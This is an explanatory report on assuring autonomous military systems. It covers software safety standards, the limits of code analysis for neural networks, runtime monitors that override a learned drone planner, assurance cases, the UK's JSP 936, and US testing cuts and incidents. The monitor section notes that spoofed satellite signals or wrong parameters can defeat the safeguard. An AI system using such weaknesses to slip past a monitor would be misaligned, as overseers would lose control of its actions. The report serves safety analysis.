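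Missing or incomplete work counts as a high risk for software with an index of 1 and a serious risk for software with an index of 2. When the risk is high, the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. If the programme does the work, its engineers use the results to reassess the original hazard, according to another set of slides from NDIA.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programmes more detailed guidance on software safety tasks. But *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which recommends borrowing from the car industry's safety standard, found that the military standard gives little guidance on specific ways to reduce a risk of a given level.

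### Why code analysis does not work for neural networks

For the armed drone, these analyses can establish that it won't drop a bomb unless the recognition software has reported a radar, and that a broken camera blocks the release. They can also expose a programming error that would send the bomb to the wrong coordinates, but they can't establish that the software identifies radars correctly.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. The Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were rules of this kind, and British investigators who examined them could see that they were too broad. A neural network has no such rules. Its code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, and its behaviour depends on the numbers it multiplies by, which training sets. A medium-sized image-recognition network may have 25 million of these numbers.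 A reviewer could confirm that every line of code is correct and still not know whether a drone using the network will attack a civilian vehicle such as a milk tanker.

Engineers also record which lines of ordinary software their tests have run, since an untested line may hide a fault. This record is almost useless for a neural network, because processing a single picture runs nearly all of its code.

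Tracing requirements fails for a similar reason. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the lines that enforce a requirement such as "do not release below 200 metres", but nobody can point to the numbers that make a network distinguish a radar from a satellite dish. The requirement itself is also incomplete, because nobody can write down what a radar looks like from every angle in every kind of dust. That difficulty is part of why engineers need a network. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) lists the ability to cope with such complicated surroundings as one of AI's key strengths.

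Mathematicians can prove some things about networks, for example that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture will not change how the network classifies it. These proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, and they do not cover the changes a drone is more likely to meet, such as a tarpaulin over a truck. Reviewers should also examine the training data, but a network can learn the wrong lesson even from a good set of pictures, for example that radars stand on sand.

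The Department of Defense says on its system-safety page that autonomous systems and AI make it imperative to develop system safety further. Engineers have two main ways to certify a system that contains a component they can't fully check. They can limit what the component can do, or they can argue from many kinds of evidence that the whole system is safe enough.

### A monitor that enforces a keep-out zone

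The Defense Science Board accepted in 2016 that a system's trustworthiness would vary in use and that the system would need to detect and deal with these changes as they happened. Run-time assurance does this with a small, thoroughly checked program that monitors a complicated one and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit. On the X-62A test aircraft, safety pilots did this job.

Suppose a drone that can hover has a learned route planner and must stay out of the approach path to a civilian airport. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

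1. It reads the drone's position and speed from its own sensors.
2. It works out how much distance the drone would need to stop.
3. It compares this with the distance to the edge of the zone.
4. If there is room to spare, it passes on the planner's commands. If there isn't, it blocks them and a simple backup controller brings the drone to a hover.

The distance needed is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

where v is the speed towards the zone, t is the delay before the drone starts to slow down, a is the rate at which it slows, and e is the largest likely error in its position. At 20 metres a second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the distance is

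(20 × 0.5) + 20²/(2 × 4) + 5 = 65 metres.

The monitor therefore takes over when the drone is 65 metres from the edge, regardless of how the planner works or why it headed for the airport. Engineers can check the formula for every speed the drone can reach, and the monitor's program is short enough to analyse line by line, which they can't usefully do with the planner.

Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not react, takes control and pulls up.

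The guarantee holds only if the figures in the formula are correct. If the drone carries a heavy load and can slow down at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 115 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes 65 will let it run up to 50 metres into the zone. An enemy who sends false satellite signals can make the monitor protect the wrong airspace. The backup also has to be safe. A drone can hover for a while, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a drone that hovers under fire may soon be shot down.

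Under a literal reading of MIL-STD-882, adding a monitor does little to reduce the required analysis. One independent safeguard moves the planner from category 1 to category 2, but the index stays at 1 because a collision with an airliner is catastrophic, so the planner's code must still be analysed. Only redundant, independent safeguards would relax the index to 2. This seems too strict for the planner, though it does discourage programmes from relying on one small program to prevent such a collision.

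The Defense Science Board's 2016 study also included a more ambitious design, an "on-line processor" for verifying and validating a system and improving its performance. This fits the Board's idea of a robot that carries its own simulator, which could predict problems that a distance check would miss, such as a truck tipping over on a slope. But a simulator would be much harder to verify than the keep-out monitor, and an error in it could let a dangerous order through.

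### Why no simple monitor can recognise a lawful target

The keep-out monitor works because instruments can measure the few quantities that determine whether the drone is about to enter the zone. Whether a target is lawful can't be determined from a few such measurements. Under the law of war, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They also may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

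No sensor measures whether something is a military objective. A monitor that checked the drone's classifications would itself have to recognise trucks, radars and people, the task for which the designers chose a neural network. They would then have two networks to certify, and both might have the same weaknesses.

Simple monitors can still enforce limits that make an unlawful attack less likely. A monitor could block weapon release outside a set area, after a set time, near any building on a no-strike list, or when the supposed radar is not transmitting. A mobile weather radar parked in the area could pass all these checks. So could an enemy radar with a family sheltering next to it. Deciding whether that attack would be lawful means weighing the family's lives against the value of destroying the radar.

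The commander therefore has to decide as much as possible before launch, above all where the drone will operate. A monitor can keep the drone inside that area but can't detect that refugees have arrived there.

### An assurance case and its weakest link

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. British safety engineers have long used the same idea under the name "safety case". A case can combine evidence that no single test would provide, and it shows the person approving the system where the argument depends on an assumption.

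For the armed drone, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to hunt one model of radar, in one area, for 40 minutes at a time, without an operator's approval. A short version of the case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays in its area | Analysis of the monitor's code; flight tests | An enemy may send false position signals |
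| It drops a bomb only after its software reports a radar | Analysis of the circuits and code; tests with broken parts | Combat damage may cause new faults |
| **Weakest link:** the software very rarely reports a radar when it sees something else | No mistakes on 3,000 pictures of other vehicles | The pictures may not resemble the vehicles, light and dust in the area |
| Few civilians will be in the area | The commander's intelligence | People may arrive during the flight |
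| Someone will ground the drone if conditions change | A monitoring plan and trained staff | Staff may not notice the change |

The recognition claim is weak even if the pictures are perfectly representative. With 3,000 correct answers, testers can say with 95% confidence that the software is wrong about fewer than one vehicle in 1,000. Suppose the drone sees 20 civilian trucks on each flight. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 100 flights would be

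1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86, or 86%.

The true error rate may be far lower, but the evidence doesn't show this. Whether officials call the hazard "occasional" or "probable", it is a high risk in the matrix, so the service's head of acquisition must sign for it. If the pictures are unrepresentative, the error rate could be higher still, and more pictures from the same collection wouldn't help. The programme would do better to gather pictures from the area itself, or to require the operator's approval again and give the operator a second source of information.

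An assurance case can also give false comfort, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. To be useful, an assurance case needs an independent reviewer who looks for what is missing.

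American weapons-safety boards work mainly from a Safety Data Package, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide*. A programme could include an assurance case in the package, and should do so for a learned component, because a board that receives only analyses and test reports has to work out for itself how they combine to support a claim of safety.

### Britain's JSP 936

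JSP 936, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is a single set of rules for AI throughout the ministry, and it applies from the first idea for a system until its disposal. It covers autonomous vehicles, image recognition, and software that helps staff plan operations or runs personnel services, but exempts ordinary search engines and low-risk office tools. A program that recommends targets to an officer would therefore fall under JSP 936, though not under Directive 3000.09.

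The heads of the ministry's main organisations are responsible for how their staff develop and use AI, and must make sure that anyone they delegate this to is competent and has enough resources. The rules also created the post of Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. UK Defence Journal reported, in an article on the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), that every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed one. "Risk owners", officials who answer for particular risks, must judge throughout a system's life whether there is enough evidence to rely on it. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit advises on policy, and the Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance. The centre has also published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as a guide to the evidence the ministry will expect from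 suppliers.

Under JSP 936, confidence in a system must be in proportion to how much people rely on it. Much of the evidence concerns where a system will work and what happens when it doesn't:

- Teams that adapt a civilian robot or vehicle must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test how much worse it performs in them.
- If an AI component carries a major risk, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get the decision agreed at the right level.
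- If software advises an operator, the team should identify other sources of the same information, so that it understands how far the software influences the decision.
- Teams must take legal advice at the start of a project and at later stages where it is relevant.

The advice on alternative sources in JSP 936 addresses the weakness that makes operator approval such a doubtful safeguard in the American classification. It is only a recommendation, though, because it uses "should", which in JSP 936 means good practice, rather than "must", which means an obligation.

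The ministry deliberately provides no scale of dependability and no list of acceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, whatever the task, and that teams could make most ideas acceptable with enough work. It also bases its policy on "meaningful human control", the standard that the Dutch advisory councils chose in 2015.

An American programme manager can look up the armed drone in a table, find that it needs an analysis of its code, and see who must accept the risk if nobody does it. The table is clear and consistent, but the analysis it requires proves little about a neural network. JSP 936 directs a British risk owner to more relevant questions, such as whether the drone will meet conditions its makers never tested. But it doesn't specify how good the answers must be, so two careful officials could reach different decisions about the same drone.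 The American standard is also less rigid than it looks, because programmes can adapt its tables if their service approves.

British teams can also depart from JSP 936 if they assess and manage the extra risk. The Ministry of Defence's cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. According to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), the ministry reminded its ethics advisers that responsible AI "is not free" and that budgets have to cover technical assurance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements and sets out practical problems in applying them. The requirements are public, but Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not when *Supporting Resources*, a page for teams developing military AI, described it.

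## What the armed forces did with the advice

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board reported that no uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before US forces fielded it. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently needed drones and bomb-disposal robots, so the services sent prototypes to war before their developers had finished the usual steps. The Board listed no systems to support its claim, but it was writing to the official in charge of buying them, who was well placed to know of any exceptions.

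### Learning the machines in combat

The services used the drones without much of the normal preparation. Spare parts were often unavailable, nobody had settled how many people each system needed, and the networks could not carry all the data the drones collected. The Defense Science Board said that training and plans for using the machines were immature, "often leaving the troops unprepared". Crews worked out many of the drones' uses and limits in combat.

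Some of what they worked out was very valuable. Most crewed forces kept surveillance and attack separate, so one aircraft found a target and another had to come to attack it. Arming the Predator removed the wait for a second aircraft, which mattered when a target might be in view for only a few minutes. Troops also used drones over convoy routes to spot people planting bombs and follow them afterwards, so they could pursue the bomb maker as well as clear the bomb. The Board admired this ingenuity and noted that other advanced systems had gone to war just as unprepared. If the department had held back every drone until it passed an operational test, more soldiers would probably have died.

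Combat was still a poor substitute for testing. Most combat experience with drones came from wars in which the United States controlled the air and the enemy posed little threat to them. Thousands of successful flights in those wars gave little evidence of how the aircraft would cope with jamming, cyberattacks or modern air defences, all of which an operational test can include. Soldiers under fire may also work round a fault without reporting it to the designer.

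### What became of the main recommendations

The Board expected the end of those wars to give the department time to improve. Two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) help to show how much it did. In December 2025 the GAO compared the department's testing policies with leading practices in product development and made 13 recommendations. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined what happened after the department cut its operational test office in May 2025.

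| Advice in 2012 | What was done | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle, and own it | The Air Force owns the standard that connects mission software to its planned uncrewed combat aircraft | The service can change suppliers more easily, but owning a standard is less than owning the software |
| Develop test methods for machines that choose their own actions | The department issued a manual in 2024 and two guidebooks in 2025 | Testers have better guidance, but GAO still had to recommend involving them when programmes plan a purchase |
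| Improve the test ranges | The Board repeated the request in 2024 | Range safety rules still limited tests of autonomous systems in 2025, according to CNAS |
| Build a workforce that understands AI and robotics | The Board asked again for trained testers in 2024; the department cut its operational test office in 2025 | GAO found that the remaining staff lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes |
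| Give operators in every service one way to report problems to designers | The 2026 software instruction lets testers use data from systems in service | GAO recommended that policies require continuing input from users |
| Practise against an enemy's drones in war games and exercises | The department set up a counter-drone task force in August 2025 | Unauthorised drones were still flying over US bases in 2026 |

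The department acted most on advice it could meet by writing a document or setting a standard, and least on advice that required hiring people or rebuilding ranges, which costs more and takes longer.

### Software that can move between vehicles

In the years before 2012, the services bought drones mostly as aircraft, with software supplied by the maker. The Defense Science Board found that most of this software belonged to the contractors. If the Army wanted one of its robots to do something new, it had to go back to the original maker. The stages of a purchase also suited hardware, so managers treated autonomy as an later addition, even when the vehicle lacked the computing power or the right sensors for it.

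The Board wanted the services to reverse the order and have each programme first develop an autonomy package with published interfaces (the rules by which other software and equipment connect to it). The government would own the package and give it to whichever company built the vehicle. If a service insisted on buying the package and the vehicle together, it should at least own the source code and enough documentation for another company to upgrade the software. Each service was to start with one project, preferably on a vehicle it already had.

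Parts of the department had already begun to do this. The Naval Undersea Warfare Center owned a common body of code for underwater vehicles and paid companies to improve it. Another Navy laboratory had built a control station that could operate several kinds of vehicle, and the Navy was using it for the drone boats carried by the Littoral Combat Ship. The Army was developing one control station for all its small drones.

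The Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft are the most prominent attempt so far. Collins Aerospace and Shield AI supply mission software for the two prototypes, which are made by General Atomics and Anduril. The software connects to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a standard the Air Force owns. In February 2026 the service said it had integrated Collins software with the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software with Anduril's. A new software company could now compete without building an aircraft, which is much of what the Board wanted. But owning the architecture doesn't by itself give the Air Force the suppliers' source code, so a supplier could still be the only company able to repair its own program.

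Separating mission programs from aircraft also adds to the testing. If the Air Force had four kinds of aircraft and five programs that could run on any of them, it would have 20 combinations. Updating each program three times a year would produce 60 new combinations to check. A common standard should let testers reuse much of their work, but it ensures only that two products can exchange messages. A program may still send a valid command for a tight turn to an aircraft that is too heavily loaded to make it.

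### Test methods, ranges and staff

The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force expected its research programme on test methods to lead to changes at test ranges, and wanted testers with skills in robotics, AI, networks and systems engineering. It also wanted the government to offer AI and software experts proper careers so that they would stay. In 2024 the Board still listed modern test infrastructure and a trained test workforce among the four things the department needed in order to change its approach. The repetition suggests that the earlier advice had not solved the problem, though it does not prove that nothing had happened in between.

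The department's reply to GAO's 2025 audit is a more direct measure. According to GAO, the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The recommendations included bringing testers into the planning of a purchase, testing in repeated rounds and using detailed digital models of a system. In August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that the department and the services had carried out none of the 13. The members were arguing against his policies in the letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), but their claim is specific enough that the department could refute it if it were wrong.

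Early involvement matters a great deal for autonomous systems because, after the company signs its contract, the department may have to pay extra for a record of the system's decisions.

### Getting lessons back to designers

The Defense Science Board distinguished training a crew with an autonomous machine from training a human crew. A commander can change the tactics of an ordinary crew that performs badly, but correcting a machine may require changing its software, so complaints have to get beyond the battalion to be useful. The Board therefore asked for a single way for operators in all the services to report what their machines did in training and in combat. It also wanted engineers and operators to meet regularly to work on problems taken from real missions.

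The Board suggested that units start training before a machine was finished, with a person playing its part. A driver could control a truck strictly by the rules that engineers planned to give the software, including a rule to stop for every pedestrian. If the soldiers behind the truck then spent an hour stuck in a market street, they would have found a fault in the design before anyone had written the program. The Board also wanted this training to check whether a system would need as few people as its supporters promised.

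The services have often learned quickly within a single project, as engineers did with the X-62A test aircraft. Carrying a lesson from one programme or service to another is harder. In December 2025, GAO was still recommending that policies require continuing input from users, 13 years after the Board had asked for it.

### The 2025 cut to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation after soldiers' M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also put the senior civilian leaders on leave and gave officials seven days to end the contracts that supplied extra staff.

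The memorandum said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get weapons to the forces quickly. It promised savings of more than $300 million a year and told the office to concentrate on what the law requires. It did not name the redundant functions or explain how the savings were calculated.

Sources count the staff cut differently. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff before the order at 94, including 82 civilians. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which were presumably vacant. The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes than before, though *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives different totals from GAO's.

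| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military staff | 94 | 45 allowed |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes overseen, by GAO's count | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes overseen, by POGO's count | 251 | 152 |

On GAO's figures, the office went from about two programmes per authorised civilian post to nearly six. The starting ratio was about three if we count only the 82 civilians in post before the cut. These ratios measure workload only roughly, because some programmes need far more attention than others and some staff do other work.

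GAO's audit found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. Some had to oversee programmes in areas of warfare they did not know. For about two months, staff also lacked access to central test data, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the data under contract and the order had ended the institute's support. The department depended on one contractor for its test records, as it had earlier depended on drone makers for their software. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needed its own store of test data.

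According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO is concerned that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". This is a warning about risk, not evidence that a particular faulty weapon has already reached troops. Such evidence would be hard to find if nobody had documented the fault.

Critics argue that the office can no longer do even the work the law requires. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* notes that contractors used to fill gaps in the staff's expertise, so the order created a shortage and also removed the usual way to fill it. POGO also objected that the office had dropped operational testing of the Army's new XM7 rifle, the planned successor to the M16 family.

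The members of Congress complained that by May 2026 the department had still given no analysis to justify the cut. They also quoted GAO's finding that the office was only then analysing its staff and workload. The department may well have been right that some work was duplicated, since the services run most tests themselves, but it would have been better to finish that analysis before choosing the number 30.

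The middle tier of acquisition is a fast-track route for buying prototypes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on this route in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. Staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid operational testing. Coverage may also have been low before the cut. But if the staff are right, a service could now routinely avoid operational testing, as one did in 2003 because of a war.

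According to the letter, the department had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its official website by 31 July 2026. Drone designers can no longer use them to learn what went wrong with other drones, and it is harder for people outside the department to judge whether the smaller office is doing its job.

### Drone boats off California

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents during Navy tests that summer. In the first, an autonomous boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers got him out, and he declined medical attention. In the second, a few weeks later, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea had made one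 of those two boats, and its rival Saronic had made the other.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were caused by a mix of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' systems and external autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces, then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The Navy declined to comment on the accidents, so the public account relies on unnamed sources.

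If that account is right, the boats failed partly at the interface that the Board's advice creates between the software and the vehicle. Separating the two makes either one easier to replace, but someone then has to make sure that both are working from the same information. When a boat is under tow, for example, the people on the water know that its engine must stay off, and the onboard system may have that information too, but a separate program may still be carrying out its last order. Physically disconnecting the engine before towing would protect the crew whichever program was wrong.

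The collision shows a different weakness. Stopping is often safest for a faulty boat operating alone, but a stopped boat becomes an obstacle when others are moving nearby, so testers have to check how the others react when one fails.

Accidents like these are also a reason to test, because it is much better to find a fault off California than during a war, provided that the people running the test are safe. In June 2026, according to a Defense One headline, a Navy drone boat rescued a helicopter crew from the sea, apparently for the first time. The rescue is impressive, but it doesn't show how often drone boats still stall.

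### A laser at Fort Bliss

The other failure involved a laser for shooting down drones. On 9 February 2026, US border officers at Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's international airport, fired it at what they took to be a drug cartel's drones but hit metallic party balloons. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion column, reports that Hegseth had approved lending the laser to the border agency the month before. Nobody had coordinated its use with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the airport. The dispute soon involved Congress and the White House.

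The laser apparently worked. The officers misidentified the target, and the agencies had not agreed how to use a powerful laser beside a busy airport. A test of whether the beam can destroy a drone would not have revealed either problem. An operational test with typical users in a realistic setting might have revealed both, if its planners had thought to include balloons and airliners.

### The push for speed in 2026

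The department has decided that its main problem is delay. In June 2026 it created a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The manager oversees spending on drones and counter-drone weapons across the services. In principle this makes some of the Board's old advice easier to carry out, because one office could require common interfaces and share lessons between programmes.

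On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have some of the powers of a military service. Each service would also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The team planning the command is called Project Agincourt.

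The team has a year. Vincent obtained its memorandum of 30 November, which sets these deadlines:

- By 4 December 2026 it will direct the services on careers in robotics.
- By 31 December it will consult Congress on the powers the command needs.
- By 7 January 2027 it will nominate the first commander.
- By 1 October 2027 the command will begin limited operations.

A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not pass any in time, the memorandum says, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

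Robotics careers would meet part of the Board's request for a skilled workforce, though a sailor who can operate a drone boat does not necessarily know how to test one. The memorandum describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed forces quickly, adapting them and spending less than the enemy on each exchange. A commander with that mission will want weapons soon, so the command needs people who can say that a weapon isn't ready, preferably people whose performance reviews the commander does not write.

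The most detailed changes concern weapons against drones. Hegseth signed a memorandum on them on 28 September and the department published it on 2 October, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government. It covers four causes of delay: permission to connect equipment to military networks, permission to use radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. The department also published a summary, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces. Its main rules are:

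- Once a weapon has had a safety review, the services may not review the same version and set-up again for the same use, unless a "material change" has added a risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials must use relevant approvals and test results from elsewhere to speed up comparable decisions.
- If tests show that the risk is low or manageable, officials should give a temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues.
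- An official who refuses a request must give written reasons and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the department's counter-drone work.
- If an official does not act within 30 days, the person who asked must tell the secretary's office.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials are to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate legal support, including a line about a review before fielding. Finished legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The department did not immediately explain the change.

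The memorandum does not change the rules on when someone may use a counter-drone weapon, and it forbids compromises on public safety. It applies only to these weapons, but Trump's June order on military AI and the revised targeting doctrine also anticipate faster use of autonomy.

### What delay costs

The department has a strong case. In 2012 the Defense Science Board warned that an enemy could launch small drones secretly from the ground, and that hostile groups might fly them over military bases inside the United States. The forces then had few defences against such drones apart from fighters and expensive missiles, and the Board found little evidence that anyone was practising against such attacks. Fourteen years later, unauthorised drones were flying over American bases and commanders were still waiting for permission to use equipment that others had already tested.

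Officials have a reason to delay approvals. If a jammer interferes with an airliner, everyone will know which official approved it, but if the official waits and a drone destroys an aircraft on the ground, people will blame the enemy. The memorandum is an improvement because it records both risks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the task force's spokesman as saying that the policy supports troops by "treating administrative delay as risk".

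A simple calculation shows when he is right. Suppose that a base suffers one damaging drone attack every 600 days on average and that a new weapon would stop half of them. If a fresh safety review takes 90 days, the expected cost of waiting is

90 × (1/600) × 0.5 = 0.075 attacks.

If the review has a 5% chance of preventing an equally serious accident, the base should not wait, because 0.05 is less than 0.075. If the base is next to an airport and that chance is 20%, it should wait. These numbers are invented, and a real commander would have to guess them. But the right choice depends on the base, so a single rule for every base will be too slow in some places and too hasty in others.

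Temporary approval can avoid the choice. A base might immediately start using a new radar to find drones, use the jammer only when no aircraft are landing, and wait for the review before firing a gun. This is probably the most useful part of the memorandum. The Board's later advice to field a system while testing continues gives it some support, as long as somebody watches the results and the approval actually expires.

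### What a reused approval can hide

Repeating an identical review wastes time, but it is hard to know in advance that a review would be identical. Suppose a gun for shooting down drones has passed its safety review at a desert base, where bullets that miss fall on empty ground. The Army then sends the same gun, with the same software, to do the same job at a base beside a town. An official could reasonably say that the system, configuration and use have not changed, even though stray bullets would now fall on houses.

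A careful official would call that a material change. But officials usually discover such changes by doing the review, and under the memorandum they should not start one unless they already know of a new risk. The memorandum also gives them a reason not to look very hard, because approving is less work than refusing. The department's summary requires written reasons for a refusal and mentions no equivalent for an approval.

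The surroundings can also change even if the gun doesn't move. When the services first tested it, every small drone near the base might have been hostile. A year later, the base may have its own drones for inspecting fences and delivering parts. Software that reliably recognised small drones would then shoot down friendly ones too. The Patriot had a similar problem when crews used a system suited to ballistic missiles in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

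A gun that defends a base against drones, like a warship's self-defence gun, will usually be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09, so its safety review matters more. If the base also reuses another base's safety findings and its lawyers have 10 days for their review, nobody may look closely at how the weapon will behave in its new location.

The 10-day norm for legal reviews is less worrying than the limit on safety reviews. The 10 days start only when lawyers have the information they need, and many jammers and nets will raise the same legal questions each time. A weapon that selects targets by itself is harder to review because lawyers have to understand what it might mistake for a drone. If the test report doesn't cover this, they should say that the information is incomplete and refuse to start the 10 days.

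The department could keep most of the speed by attaching a short list of conditions to every approval. The list might give the software version, the minimum distance from houses and flight paths, the kinds of friendly aircraft used in the tests and the crew's training. For a laser at Fort Bliss, it would have had to mention the airport. A commander who wanted to reuse the approval would check each condition, and only those that differed would need a new review. The task force already plans to keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all counter-drone weapons, so it could store the lists with those records. In March 2026 it also adopted standard testing guidelines, which should make it easier for one base to use another's results.
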